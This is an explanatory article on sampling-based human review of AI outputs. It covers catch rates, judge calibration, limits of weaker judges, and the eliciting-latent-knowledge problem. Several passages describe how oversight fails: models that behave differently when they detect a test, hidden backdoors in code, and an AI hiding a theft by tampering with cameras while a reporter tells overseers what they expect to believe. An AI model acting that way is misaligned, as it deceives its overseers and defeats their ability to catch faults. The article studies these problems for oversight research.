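# Spot-check oversight of AI outputs and why it fails once a model exceeds its human auditors

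## What spot-check oversight is and when it works

In spot-check oversight, people inspect a sample of an AI system's outputs and take the results as evidence about the rest. Food inspectors and tax offices work on the same principle. The outputs may be answers to questions, medical summaries, computer code or actions on a network, and a busy system produces more of them than any staff can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code.

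When an AI agent writes a change to a company's software, such as a repair to a faulty login page, the company has to decide whether a person will review it. Programmers call the proposed change a pull request, and they merge it into the main code once it passes review. The company can have people check a random sample of changes, every change, or only the risky ones. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, chooses by risk. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a summary by the developer paddo (2026), a classifier assigns each change to a tier, and some tiers require no human reviewers.

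If the company selects the login change, a reviewer reads the edits, perhaps runs the program, and compares the result with the original request, all within the time the job allows. The reviewer then gives a verdict of pass or reject. That verdict may be wrong about the ground truth, which is whether the change actually works. The ground truth may still be unknown on the day of the review, since a hidden fault may surface months later or never.

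The company then releases a change that passed or sends a rejected one back for correction, and it may also store the verdict as training data. Often without noticing, it also treats the verdict as evidence about all the changes that nobody opened. This inference distinguishes spot-checking from proofreading, which covers only the pages that were read.

Developers also use spot checks outside code review. Before a release, testers put a set of questions to a new model, read the answers and advise whether to ship it. After the release, staff read a sample of conversations or agent logs to look for errors and misuse. During training, paid raters judge a model's answers, and these judgments have the widest effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices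 and score any answer. An algorithm then adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The raters see only a small fraction of the answers that the reward model scores, so a mistake they make regularly can affect the scores of all the answers.

### What the method assumes

A spot check is informative about the unchecked outputs only if the sample represents them. A random sample does this, within limits that depend on its size. If a company instead has people review only the riskiest tenth of its changes, it learns little about the other nine tenths, and for those it is relying on the classifier that sorted the changes.

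The reviewer must also be able to recognise a fault. Three numbers describe how well verdicts match the ground truth. The error rate is the share of outputs that are faulty, the catch rate is the chance that a reviewer rejects a faulty output, and the false alarm rate is the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer who reads them all, with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, rejects 40 faulty changes and 19 sound ones. If the catch rate falls to 20%, the same reviewer rejects 10 faulty changes and 19 sound ones. Total rejections fall from 59 to 29, and a manager who watches only that number will think the system has improved.

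Measuring a catch rate requires a set of outputs whose correctness has been established by other means, and few organisations have one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its model Claude, includes one such measurement. Staff tested an automated Claude reviewer against the company's history and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had already got past the engineers, so the figure is a catch rate for hard cases. The account gives no false alarm rate alongside it.

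Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gave a much higher figure, but the evidence for it is weaker. Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team stopped requiring human review for certain files once automated review was catching 100% of the issues there. That can only mean 100% of the issues somebody noticed, either a person reading alongside the automated review or an engineer investigating a later incident.

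Spot-checking suits work in which a good result is hard to produce but easy to confirm, because people can recognise a fault without being able to do the work themselves. For example, Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a piece of training code, which must still pass fixed correctness checks. By April 2026, its model Mythos Preview had reached a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Someone who could never have found that speed-up can still run the checks and time the code.

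Finally, a rejection must have consequences. In paddo's description of the Claude Code process, an open security finding or a failed automated test blocks the merge. If a team can ignore a rejection, or the verdict comes after the release, the review records the fault but does not remove it.

### Too much to read, too costly to judge, or beyond judging

Reviewers fall short for different reasons, which discussions of oversight often conflate. One is volume. A competent reviewer can judge each item well in a few minutes, but thousands arrive every day. Sampling works in this case because the reviewer's verdicts are reliable, and enough of them give a fair picture of all the output.

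Spot-checking works less well when each output takes a long time to judge. An expert can eventually establish whether a long code change hides a deliberate security hole, but this may take days, and no company will pay for that much work on every change. So reviewers check a far smaller sample, or they read faster and miss more problems.

Some output is beyond a reviewer's ability to judge, however long they take, and enlarging the sample then only adds more guesses. Asking what would help distinguishes this situation from the others. Hiring more reviewers relieves a backlog, and spending more hours on each item allows deeper review, but neither helps a reviewer who cannot recognise the fault. The capability gap is how far the system surpasses the reviewer at the task. As it widens, work that was slow to check becomes impossible to check.

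Scalable oversight is the research field that looks for ways a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger system. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that the main problem is mostly the time it takes people to check an AI's actions. He describes an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they spent long enough on it. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the one researchers usually picture, in which an AI's actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp.

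A developer has to oversee many actions, so it can spend only a limited amount of human labour on each, far less than the budget of the whole project. That amount determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find. Shlegeris adds that much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. A dangerous action by such a system probably wouldn't survive a review that used the entire project's resources, but it could plausibly survive the review it will actually get.

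If this is right, developers might do better to train powerful models on fewer and much more expensive human judgements, and researchers should measure how the quality of oversight changes with the money spent on it, for instance in searches for hidden backdoors in code. Researchers should also distinguish low throughput, where a team cannot produce enough verdicts, from high latency, where the verdicts come too late. A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* asked what it means to understand an action. The reply was that a reviewer need not know the best solution, only enough to tell how good the proposed one is.

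The opposing view defines the problem by the cases where review is impossible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. It proposes experiments on tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI systems of the time fail. The specialists supply the ground truth, so researchers can check whether non-specialists reach it using the method under test. On this view, cheaper review is useful but doesn't solve the main problem. Shlegeris agrees in part, conceding that when an action is so subtle that judging it would cost more than the whole project, being unable to afford the review is equivalent to being unable to perform it.

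In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote about laboratories that use AI to do AI research. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Shlegeris's diagnosis is similar, but Bodkin and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They do not accept review by other AI systems as a substitute for human oversight until it is proved adequate, and they want independent auditors to test whether the people responsible understand what they have approved. Volume also matters because reviewers who never read an output will not discover that they could not have judged it.

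### How much AI-written code people still read

Leading laboratories don't publish the share of their code that a person has read, but what they do publish suggests that this share is falling. Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of the review load, since someone has to read them or decide not to.

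The Claude Code team has gone further than most in reducing human review. It began with human review of everything. Wu told Willison that by July 2026, designated owners still read every change to the core of the product, while automated review increasingly handled the outer layers alone. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or reverts, which are changes the team has to undo. A month later, Osmani (2026) wrote in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. When a person is still involved, the review can be light. In an account of such agent reviews from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the human reviewer skims most changes for poor design and obvious problems and assumes that the code works.

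The number of changes the team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, and the share that had to be undone fell by more than 40%, paddo reports. This is good evidence about faults that show up quickly but poor evidence about others, because engineers revert a change only after noticing a problem. In personal logs, paddo also recorded 51 occasions when a second AI model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. These cases come from one developer and aren't a random sample, but they hardly suggest a catch rate near 100%.

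The evidence from OpenAI is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague who recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, which suggests that the volume of code is not the only problem.

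Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, whose review records are public. They collected pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 2,135 repositories (code collections) that 224 organisations keep on the hosting site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a change as AI-written if it carried a trace such as an agent's signature, an agent's account name or a telltale branch name. About 17% of changes did by the second quarter of 2026, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. As a proxy for attention, they used the number of comments on particular lines per thousand lines added or deleted, counting only comments from human reviewers other than the change's author. They included only merged changes that a person had reviewed, and counted at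 most 20 comments per reviewer on each change. They analysed 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk separately.

| Changes, excluding bulk accounts | Share with a human review | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.4 |
| June 2026, no AI trace | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.1 |
| June 2026, AI trace | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.1 |

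The last two columns are ratios calculated from the paper's monthly totals. Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in comments per line comes from longer changes, because reviewers leave nearly as many comments on each change as before, but each change contains far more code. This is what one would expect if volume were the constraint. People also reviewed a smaller share of the bulk accounts' changes: about half in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, although the later figure was 44% in projects active throughout the study.

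Review comments are an imperfect measure of how closely people read code. A careful reviewer may find nothing to remark on, and machine-generated files inflate the line count. Code may also have fewer problems than it used to because an automated reviewer has already checked it. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline suggests reduced attention. They also note that open-source projects differ from the leading laboratories' private work, where outsiders can't make the same count.

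## How much a random sample can show

Suppose first that the reviewer is perfect, rejecting every faulty output and passing every sound one. The only uncertainty is then which outputs end up in the sample. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, a randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that n checks turn up at least one fault is therefore

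1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 5%, 45 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. A 95% chance takes 299 checks at an error rate of 1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/p checks, where p is the error rate. A reviewer who has checked n outputs and found no faults can likewise be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean checks that limit is 1%, so the system may be wrong once in 200 outputs or never. The size of the pool hardly matters, so a reviewer learns about as much from 300 random outputs whether the pool holds ten thousand or ten million.

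Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. One example is AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. A clean result on all 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model's harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate. If the choice is between a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 and half that rate, even 100,000 clean results would not double the odds in favour of the lower one. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common harms, but that for the rarest ones developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

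### Rare, clustered and unsampled faults

Rare faults matter because a system in use produces far more output than its testers see. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 checks, but it will occur about ten times in a million outputs.

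Jones and colleagues try to forecast such faults from small tests. Even a query that gets a harmless answer has some probability of producing a harmful one, though that probability may be tiny. They estimate it for each test query, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. In their tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is better than waiting for the first failure, but the method needs a quick automatic test for the behaviour and assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did.

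Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common enough to study. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, generated a billion responses from a small language model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and recorded how often each showed simple behaviours such as swearing or switching into Chinese. They used this record to test whether various shortcuts produce realistic examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. None of the shortcuts produced realistic examples with little compute. Special prompts took little compute, but their examples were unlike those that occur naturally. Training the model on natural examples gave better results, but collecting those examples required sampling the model a great many times, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

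Faults also tend to come in clusters. A coding agent that misunderstands one software library may repeat the mistake in every change that uses it. Clustering does no harm if the company draws each output at random from the whole pool, but reviewers often find it easier to take ten changes from the same project. These changes resemble each other, so together they carry less information than ten drawn independently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to widen the margin of error to allow for this. In the extreme case, where the changes in a project are either all faulty or all sound, each project counts as one observation. Then 300 changes from 30 projects amount to 30 checks, and the chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of projects is 26% instead of 95%.

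If faults occur only in conditions that the sample leaves out, checking more sampled outputs will not find them. A company that reviews only English conversations will miss faults that appear only in Finnish. Jones and colleagues note that a trial release narrows this gap because the queries come from real users, but it cannot show how their use will change. Kaur adds that some models perform differently when they detect a test. If a model does this consistently, thousands of clean answers may provide little more evidence than a few.

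A skilled search for faults can give far more evidence than random checks. Kaur imagines a campaign of attacks that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. With the 0.1% harm rate, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. If a campaign breaks acceptable and unsafe models equally often, its failure gives no evidence, however high its success rate. A targeted search, like a review of only the riskiest changes, cannot give the overall error rate.

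### Acceptance sampling

Industry faced the same problem long before AI. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised acceptance sampling, which the US military first applied to bullets during the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors could not test them all, but sending out untested bullets was dangerous. They fired a random sample from each lot and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST stresses that the procedure is for deciding whether to accept a lot, not for estimating its quality.

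*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian et al., 2024) applies acceptance sampling to the labels that people attach to training data. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in each case, which together determine the sampling plan. Suppose a company wants to accept a large batch at least 95% of the time if 1% of it is faulty, and at most 10% of the time if 5% is faulty. It should check 132 outputs and accept the batch if it finds no more than three faults. A simpler rule, checking 45 outputs and accepting only if all are sound, is about as strict on batches with a 5% error rate, but it would reject 36% of batches with a 1% error rate.

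Acceptance sampling only decides whether a batch is good enough to accept, so it can require fewer checks than estimating the error rate. Klie and colleagues found that it needed up to 50% fewer for the same statistical guarantees. Some plans reduce the work further by starting with a small sample and taking another only if the result is unclear. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences or images when the labels inside them depend on each other. A company can use acceptance sampling to decide whether to release this week's batch of changes, but it needs an estimate of the error rate to tell whether the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

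These plans also depend on the inspector recognising a fault. An inspector can tell whether a bullet works by firing it, but a reviewer may misjudge code or a medical summary.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A reviewer with catch rate c rejects a share cp of all outputs correctly. The same reviewer also rejects a share f(1 − p) of them wrongly, where f is the false alarm rate. The total share of rejected outputs, a, is

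a = cp + f(1 − p)

Solving for the true error rate gives

p = (a − f)/(c − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where tests miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges, language models that review outputs in place of people. If c and f are known, the number of checks needed for a given precision is proportional to a(1 − a)/(c − f)². As the catch rate c falls towards the false alarm rate f, the verdicts depend less on whether the output is faulty, and the number of checks needed rises steeply.

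The table assumes a system with an error rate of 10% and a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer's catch rate starts at 90% and falls as the system's faults become harder to see. The table gives the number of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The last column gives the error rate a reviewer would estimate if they still assumed a catch rate of 90%.

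| Actual catch rate | Share of outputs rejected | Checks needed | Estimate if the reviewer assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 1,550 | 10% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 2,980 | 6.5% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 10,700 | 2.9% |
| 15% | 6% | 54,200 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5% | no number is enough | 0% |

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 15%, about 35 times as many checks are needed. A company that knew about the fall could in principle pay for the extra work. A reviewer who doesn't know about it is in a worse position, because the estimated fault rate drops from 10% to 1.2% while the system is as faulty as before. More checking makes the problem worse by narrowing the margin of error around the wrong estimate. After 54,200 checks, the reviewer would report 1.2% with a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point, and the true figure would be far outside it.

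When a reviewer cannot judge the work, the catch rate equals the false alarm rate. If both are 5%, the reviewer rejects 5% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones, so the share of rejections is 5% whatever the error rate. A larger sample therefore does not help to estimate the error rate.

Finding even one fault also becomes harder, because each check now succeeds with probability cp instead of p. At an error rate of 1%, a perfect reviewer needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a fault. A reviewer with a catch rate of 15% needs about 2,000. Those checks will reject about three faulty outputs and a hundred sound ones, which somebody then has to tell apart.

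Reporting the raw share of rejections does not avoid the problem. In the table, that share overstates the error rate when the catch rate is 90% and understates it when the catch rate is 15%. The direction also depends on how many of the system's outputs are faulty. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The share this judge rejects overstates the error rate when fewer than 25% of outputs are faulty and understates it when more are. Differences between systems therefore look smaller than they are.

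### Why verdicts alone do not give the catch rate

The correction requires the catch rate c and the false alarm rate f, which can't be determined from the verdicts. Suppose a reviewer rejects 6% of outputs. The error rate could be 10%, with a catch rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It could also be 1.2%, with a catch rate of 90% and the same false alarm rate, or 6% with a perfect reviewer. All three give the same rejection rate, so a larger sample only measures the 6% more precisely. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) makes the same point about factory inspection. One inspector's counts can be used to estimate only the product of the defect rate and the detection rate, not either rate separately, however much data is collected.

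The problem also affects verdicts that compare two answers. AI judges tend to prefer long, elaborate answers, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this bias cannot be estimated from the judges' comparisons alone and then subtracted. A strongly biased judge would be predicted to give the same verdicts as a less biased judge if elaborate answers were correspondingly better. On 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, all values of the bias fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The corrected scores came from the analyst's prior assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated.

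Information from outside the verdicts helps. Xu and colleagues use a few answers of known quality to decide whether a correction improves the ranking. With ten or more such answers, their test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although they put the upper limit on the true rate at 6%. They could also measure the bias directly by showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content.

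For a catch rate, too, a company needs outputs of known ground truth, and this calibration set has to be large. Lee and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + p²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound outputs in the calibration set. Extra checks shrink only the term with n. Take the reviewer from the table and a calibration set of 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs. Even with unlimited checks, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points when the catch rate is 90%, and about 39 when it is 15%. Nearly all of this comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so it would be better to calibrate on more sound outputs. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to find the best division.

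To find 100 faulty outputs when the error rate is 10%, a company must establish the ground truth for about 1,000 outputs. It can plant faults instead, but then it learns only how often auditors catch the kinds of fault its own staff can invent.

A catch rate describes a reviewer's performance on one system's faults, so a company should measure it again when the system changes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the new batch contains a different share of faults, provided that c and f stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition by having AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, c − f was about 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. The second model was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but with a shared calibration the corrected estimate put it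 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference is less sensitive to a poor judge. An analyst takes the judge's average score on a large set, has experts label a small set from the same system, and adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's scores. A refined version gives the judge's scores little weight if they are uninformative and relies on the expert labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which this method is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. In Fiedler's biology test, it at least put the better model ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased when the labelled outputs differ from the rest. Both methods depend on experts who can establish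 the ground truth.

### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

Even without an established ground truth, we can learn something about what two reviewers missed by comparing their findings. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Software testers have adopted the method to count bugs.

Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same code. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 10 of the second one's 15, which suggests that the first reviewer catches two thirds of all faults. If 20 faults are two thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15/10. Together the reviewers found 25 different faults, so about five remain undetected. The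 calculation assumes that every reported fault is real.

Gadrich and Katriel show that an estimate is possible even if nobody can tell which faults both reviewers found. Their method uses only the number of faults each reviewer finds in each item. If both tend to report high numbers on the same items, they are probably seeing the same faults. The method needs many items. In simulations with an average of ten faults per item and catch rates of 40% and 70%, the estimate's standard deviation was 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

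Both methods require that the reviewers miss faults independently, but some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose the code contains 60 faults and neither reviewer can recognise 30 of them. The counts could still be 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate would still be 30, half the true number. The first reviewer would appear to catch 67% of the faults but would really catch 33%. Any tendency to miss the same faults raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Reviewers who specialise, say one in security and the other in design, have the opposite effect. Two people with similar training probably share many blind spots, and so do AI reviewers whose errors are correlated. The estimate is most misleading where the capability gap is large, because then neither reviewer sees the subtlest faults.

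paddo's log of 51 second reviews cannot show how many bugs both models missed. It covers only changes that Claude had already passed, so it could not include any bugs that both models found.

### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

Even if some ground truth is indispensable, easily obtained verdicts might reduce the amount needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives the largest possible reduction. In its setting, an evaluator wants to know how often a model's outputs are correct. Experts provide the true score, right or wrong, for a small random sample, and a judge scores as many outputs as the evaluator likes. The judge may be an AI model or a group of crowdworkers, since the mathematics is the same.

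Dorner and colleagues first show why the judge's scores are not enough alone. In a simple example, a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 more. Model B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a model loses a mark whenever it is right. The judge therefore gives model A 95 and model B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right.

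Real models show this effect, though they do not fit the pattern exactly. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. An evaluator who knows only how often a judge agrees with the experts would need agreement above 99% to guarantee the right order of models that differ by a percentage point or two. Random errors do much less damage. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, kept the ranking almost intact. Errors distort the ranking when they depend on which model is under review, as they do when better models are right where the judge is wrong.

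The remedy is to combine the judge's many scores with the experts' few, as in prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this setting no other unbiased method is more precise. Even with unlimited scores from the judge, the gain is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. An evaluator who needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

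Suppose, for example, that 10% of a model's outputs are faulty and that the judge is also wrong about 10% of them. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it catches every fault but rejects 20% of the outputs, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation is then 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. As both model and judge approach perfection, the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

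The same formula applies to the reviewer in the table. With a catch rate of 90%, the reviewer is right about 94.5% of outputs, which is better than the system's 90%, and the factor is about 2.3. With a catch rate of 15%, the reviewer is still right about 87% of outputs, but the factor is 1.016, so an unlimited supply of these verdicts is worth only as much as 1.6% more expert labels. A reviewer who passed everything unread would be right about 90% of outputs, so accuracy is a poor guide to a reviewer's usefulness when most outputs are correct.

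Dorner and colleagues then calculated the factor for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU it was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a right-or-wrong verdict helped a little, but the factor stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped either. The theorem does not depend on these particular models, which are now old.

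The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 20. Such a judge is plausible where checking is much easier than doing the task, as when a program only has to pass fixed tests. For other work, a company would have to show that its reviewers make far fewer mistakes than the system they review.

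## Outputs that pass a check for the wrong reasons

A reviewer can judge every sampled output correctly and still be wrong about later outputs. The sampling calculations use only the share of faulty outputs, so a lucky answer counts the same as a well-founded one. This does no harm while the system keeps doing the work that the sample came from. When a company moves the system to harder problems or new customers, the system's good record is useful evidence only if whatever produced the good outputs will also work there.

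One way a pass can mislead is that the system may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The answer is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

An output may also meet the reviewer's standard without being good, so the reviewer wrongly approves it. Experts who graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found many that were well structured and plausible but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps. A less expert reader could easily have passed them, and training a model on such verdicts can make persuasive errors more likely.

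A system may behave well only under the conditions of the test. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2023) that good behaviour on training cases does not guarantee good behaviour on other cases.

### Why further checks may not help

Suppose two systems, A and B, give the same output in every case where the reviewer can establish the ground truth, but different outputs in some other cases. Any check result is then equally likely whichever system the company has. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds of A over B by the ratio of its probability under A to its probability under B, which here is always 1. A reviewer who starts with even odds will therefore still have even odds however many checks they run.

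A large enough sample eventually turns up rare faults, but here the reviewer could look at a case where A and B differ and still not know which is right. The reviewer may even favour the wrong system. If A gives the true answer and B gives the answer the reviewer expects, the reviewer will mark A down wherever the two differ.

Confidence in A therefore has to come from something other than these checks, such as knowledge of the system's training or internal workings, though the argument does not make B likely.

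### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and mechanical devices. A part of the AI called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

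Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with a camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

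| What happens | What the cameras show | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Answer people would mark as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, so both reporters get the same ratings. In the third row, people would mark the honest answer wrong. If the training data includes a few such cases, they favour the human simulator, because it reproduces human mistakes.

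Extra cameras would expose some thefts, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the footage and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation compatible with the footage, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary with the internal state but still reveal nothing about tampering.

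The size of this threat to real systems depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method with a plausible way to fail. But they think training might well produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on. Translation would be harder if the predictor's concepts were very different from human ones, for instance if it represented what was at each point in space and had no separate concept of a diamond.

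### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so reviewers can grade the reasoning too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of training on answers and training on reasoning steps, using primary-school word problems. They trained some language models on final answers alone and others on feedback about individual steps. Both approaches produced similar rates of wrong answers. But among correctly answered problems, one model rewarded only for its answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for a model trained on graded steps. These figures depend heavily on the graders. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if two graders must agree on a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

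Mang and colleagues found a larger benefit on harder mathematics. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards from a second model that graded each whole solution against a rubric for that problem. For comparison, they trained another copy on right answers alone. Each copy then had 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The copy trained on answers produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the copy trained on rubrics did so for 62.6%. "Miracle steps", in which the right result appears without a valid derivation, fell by 71%. Counting right answers alone would still overstate the rubric-trained copy's success by 21 percentage points.

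Some miracle steps are probably recalled answers. Mang and colleagues had the model trained on answers respond without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely responses. These included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other reasoning faults.

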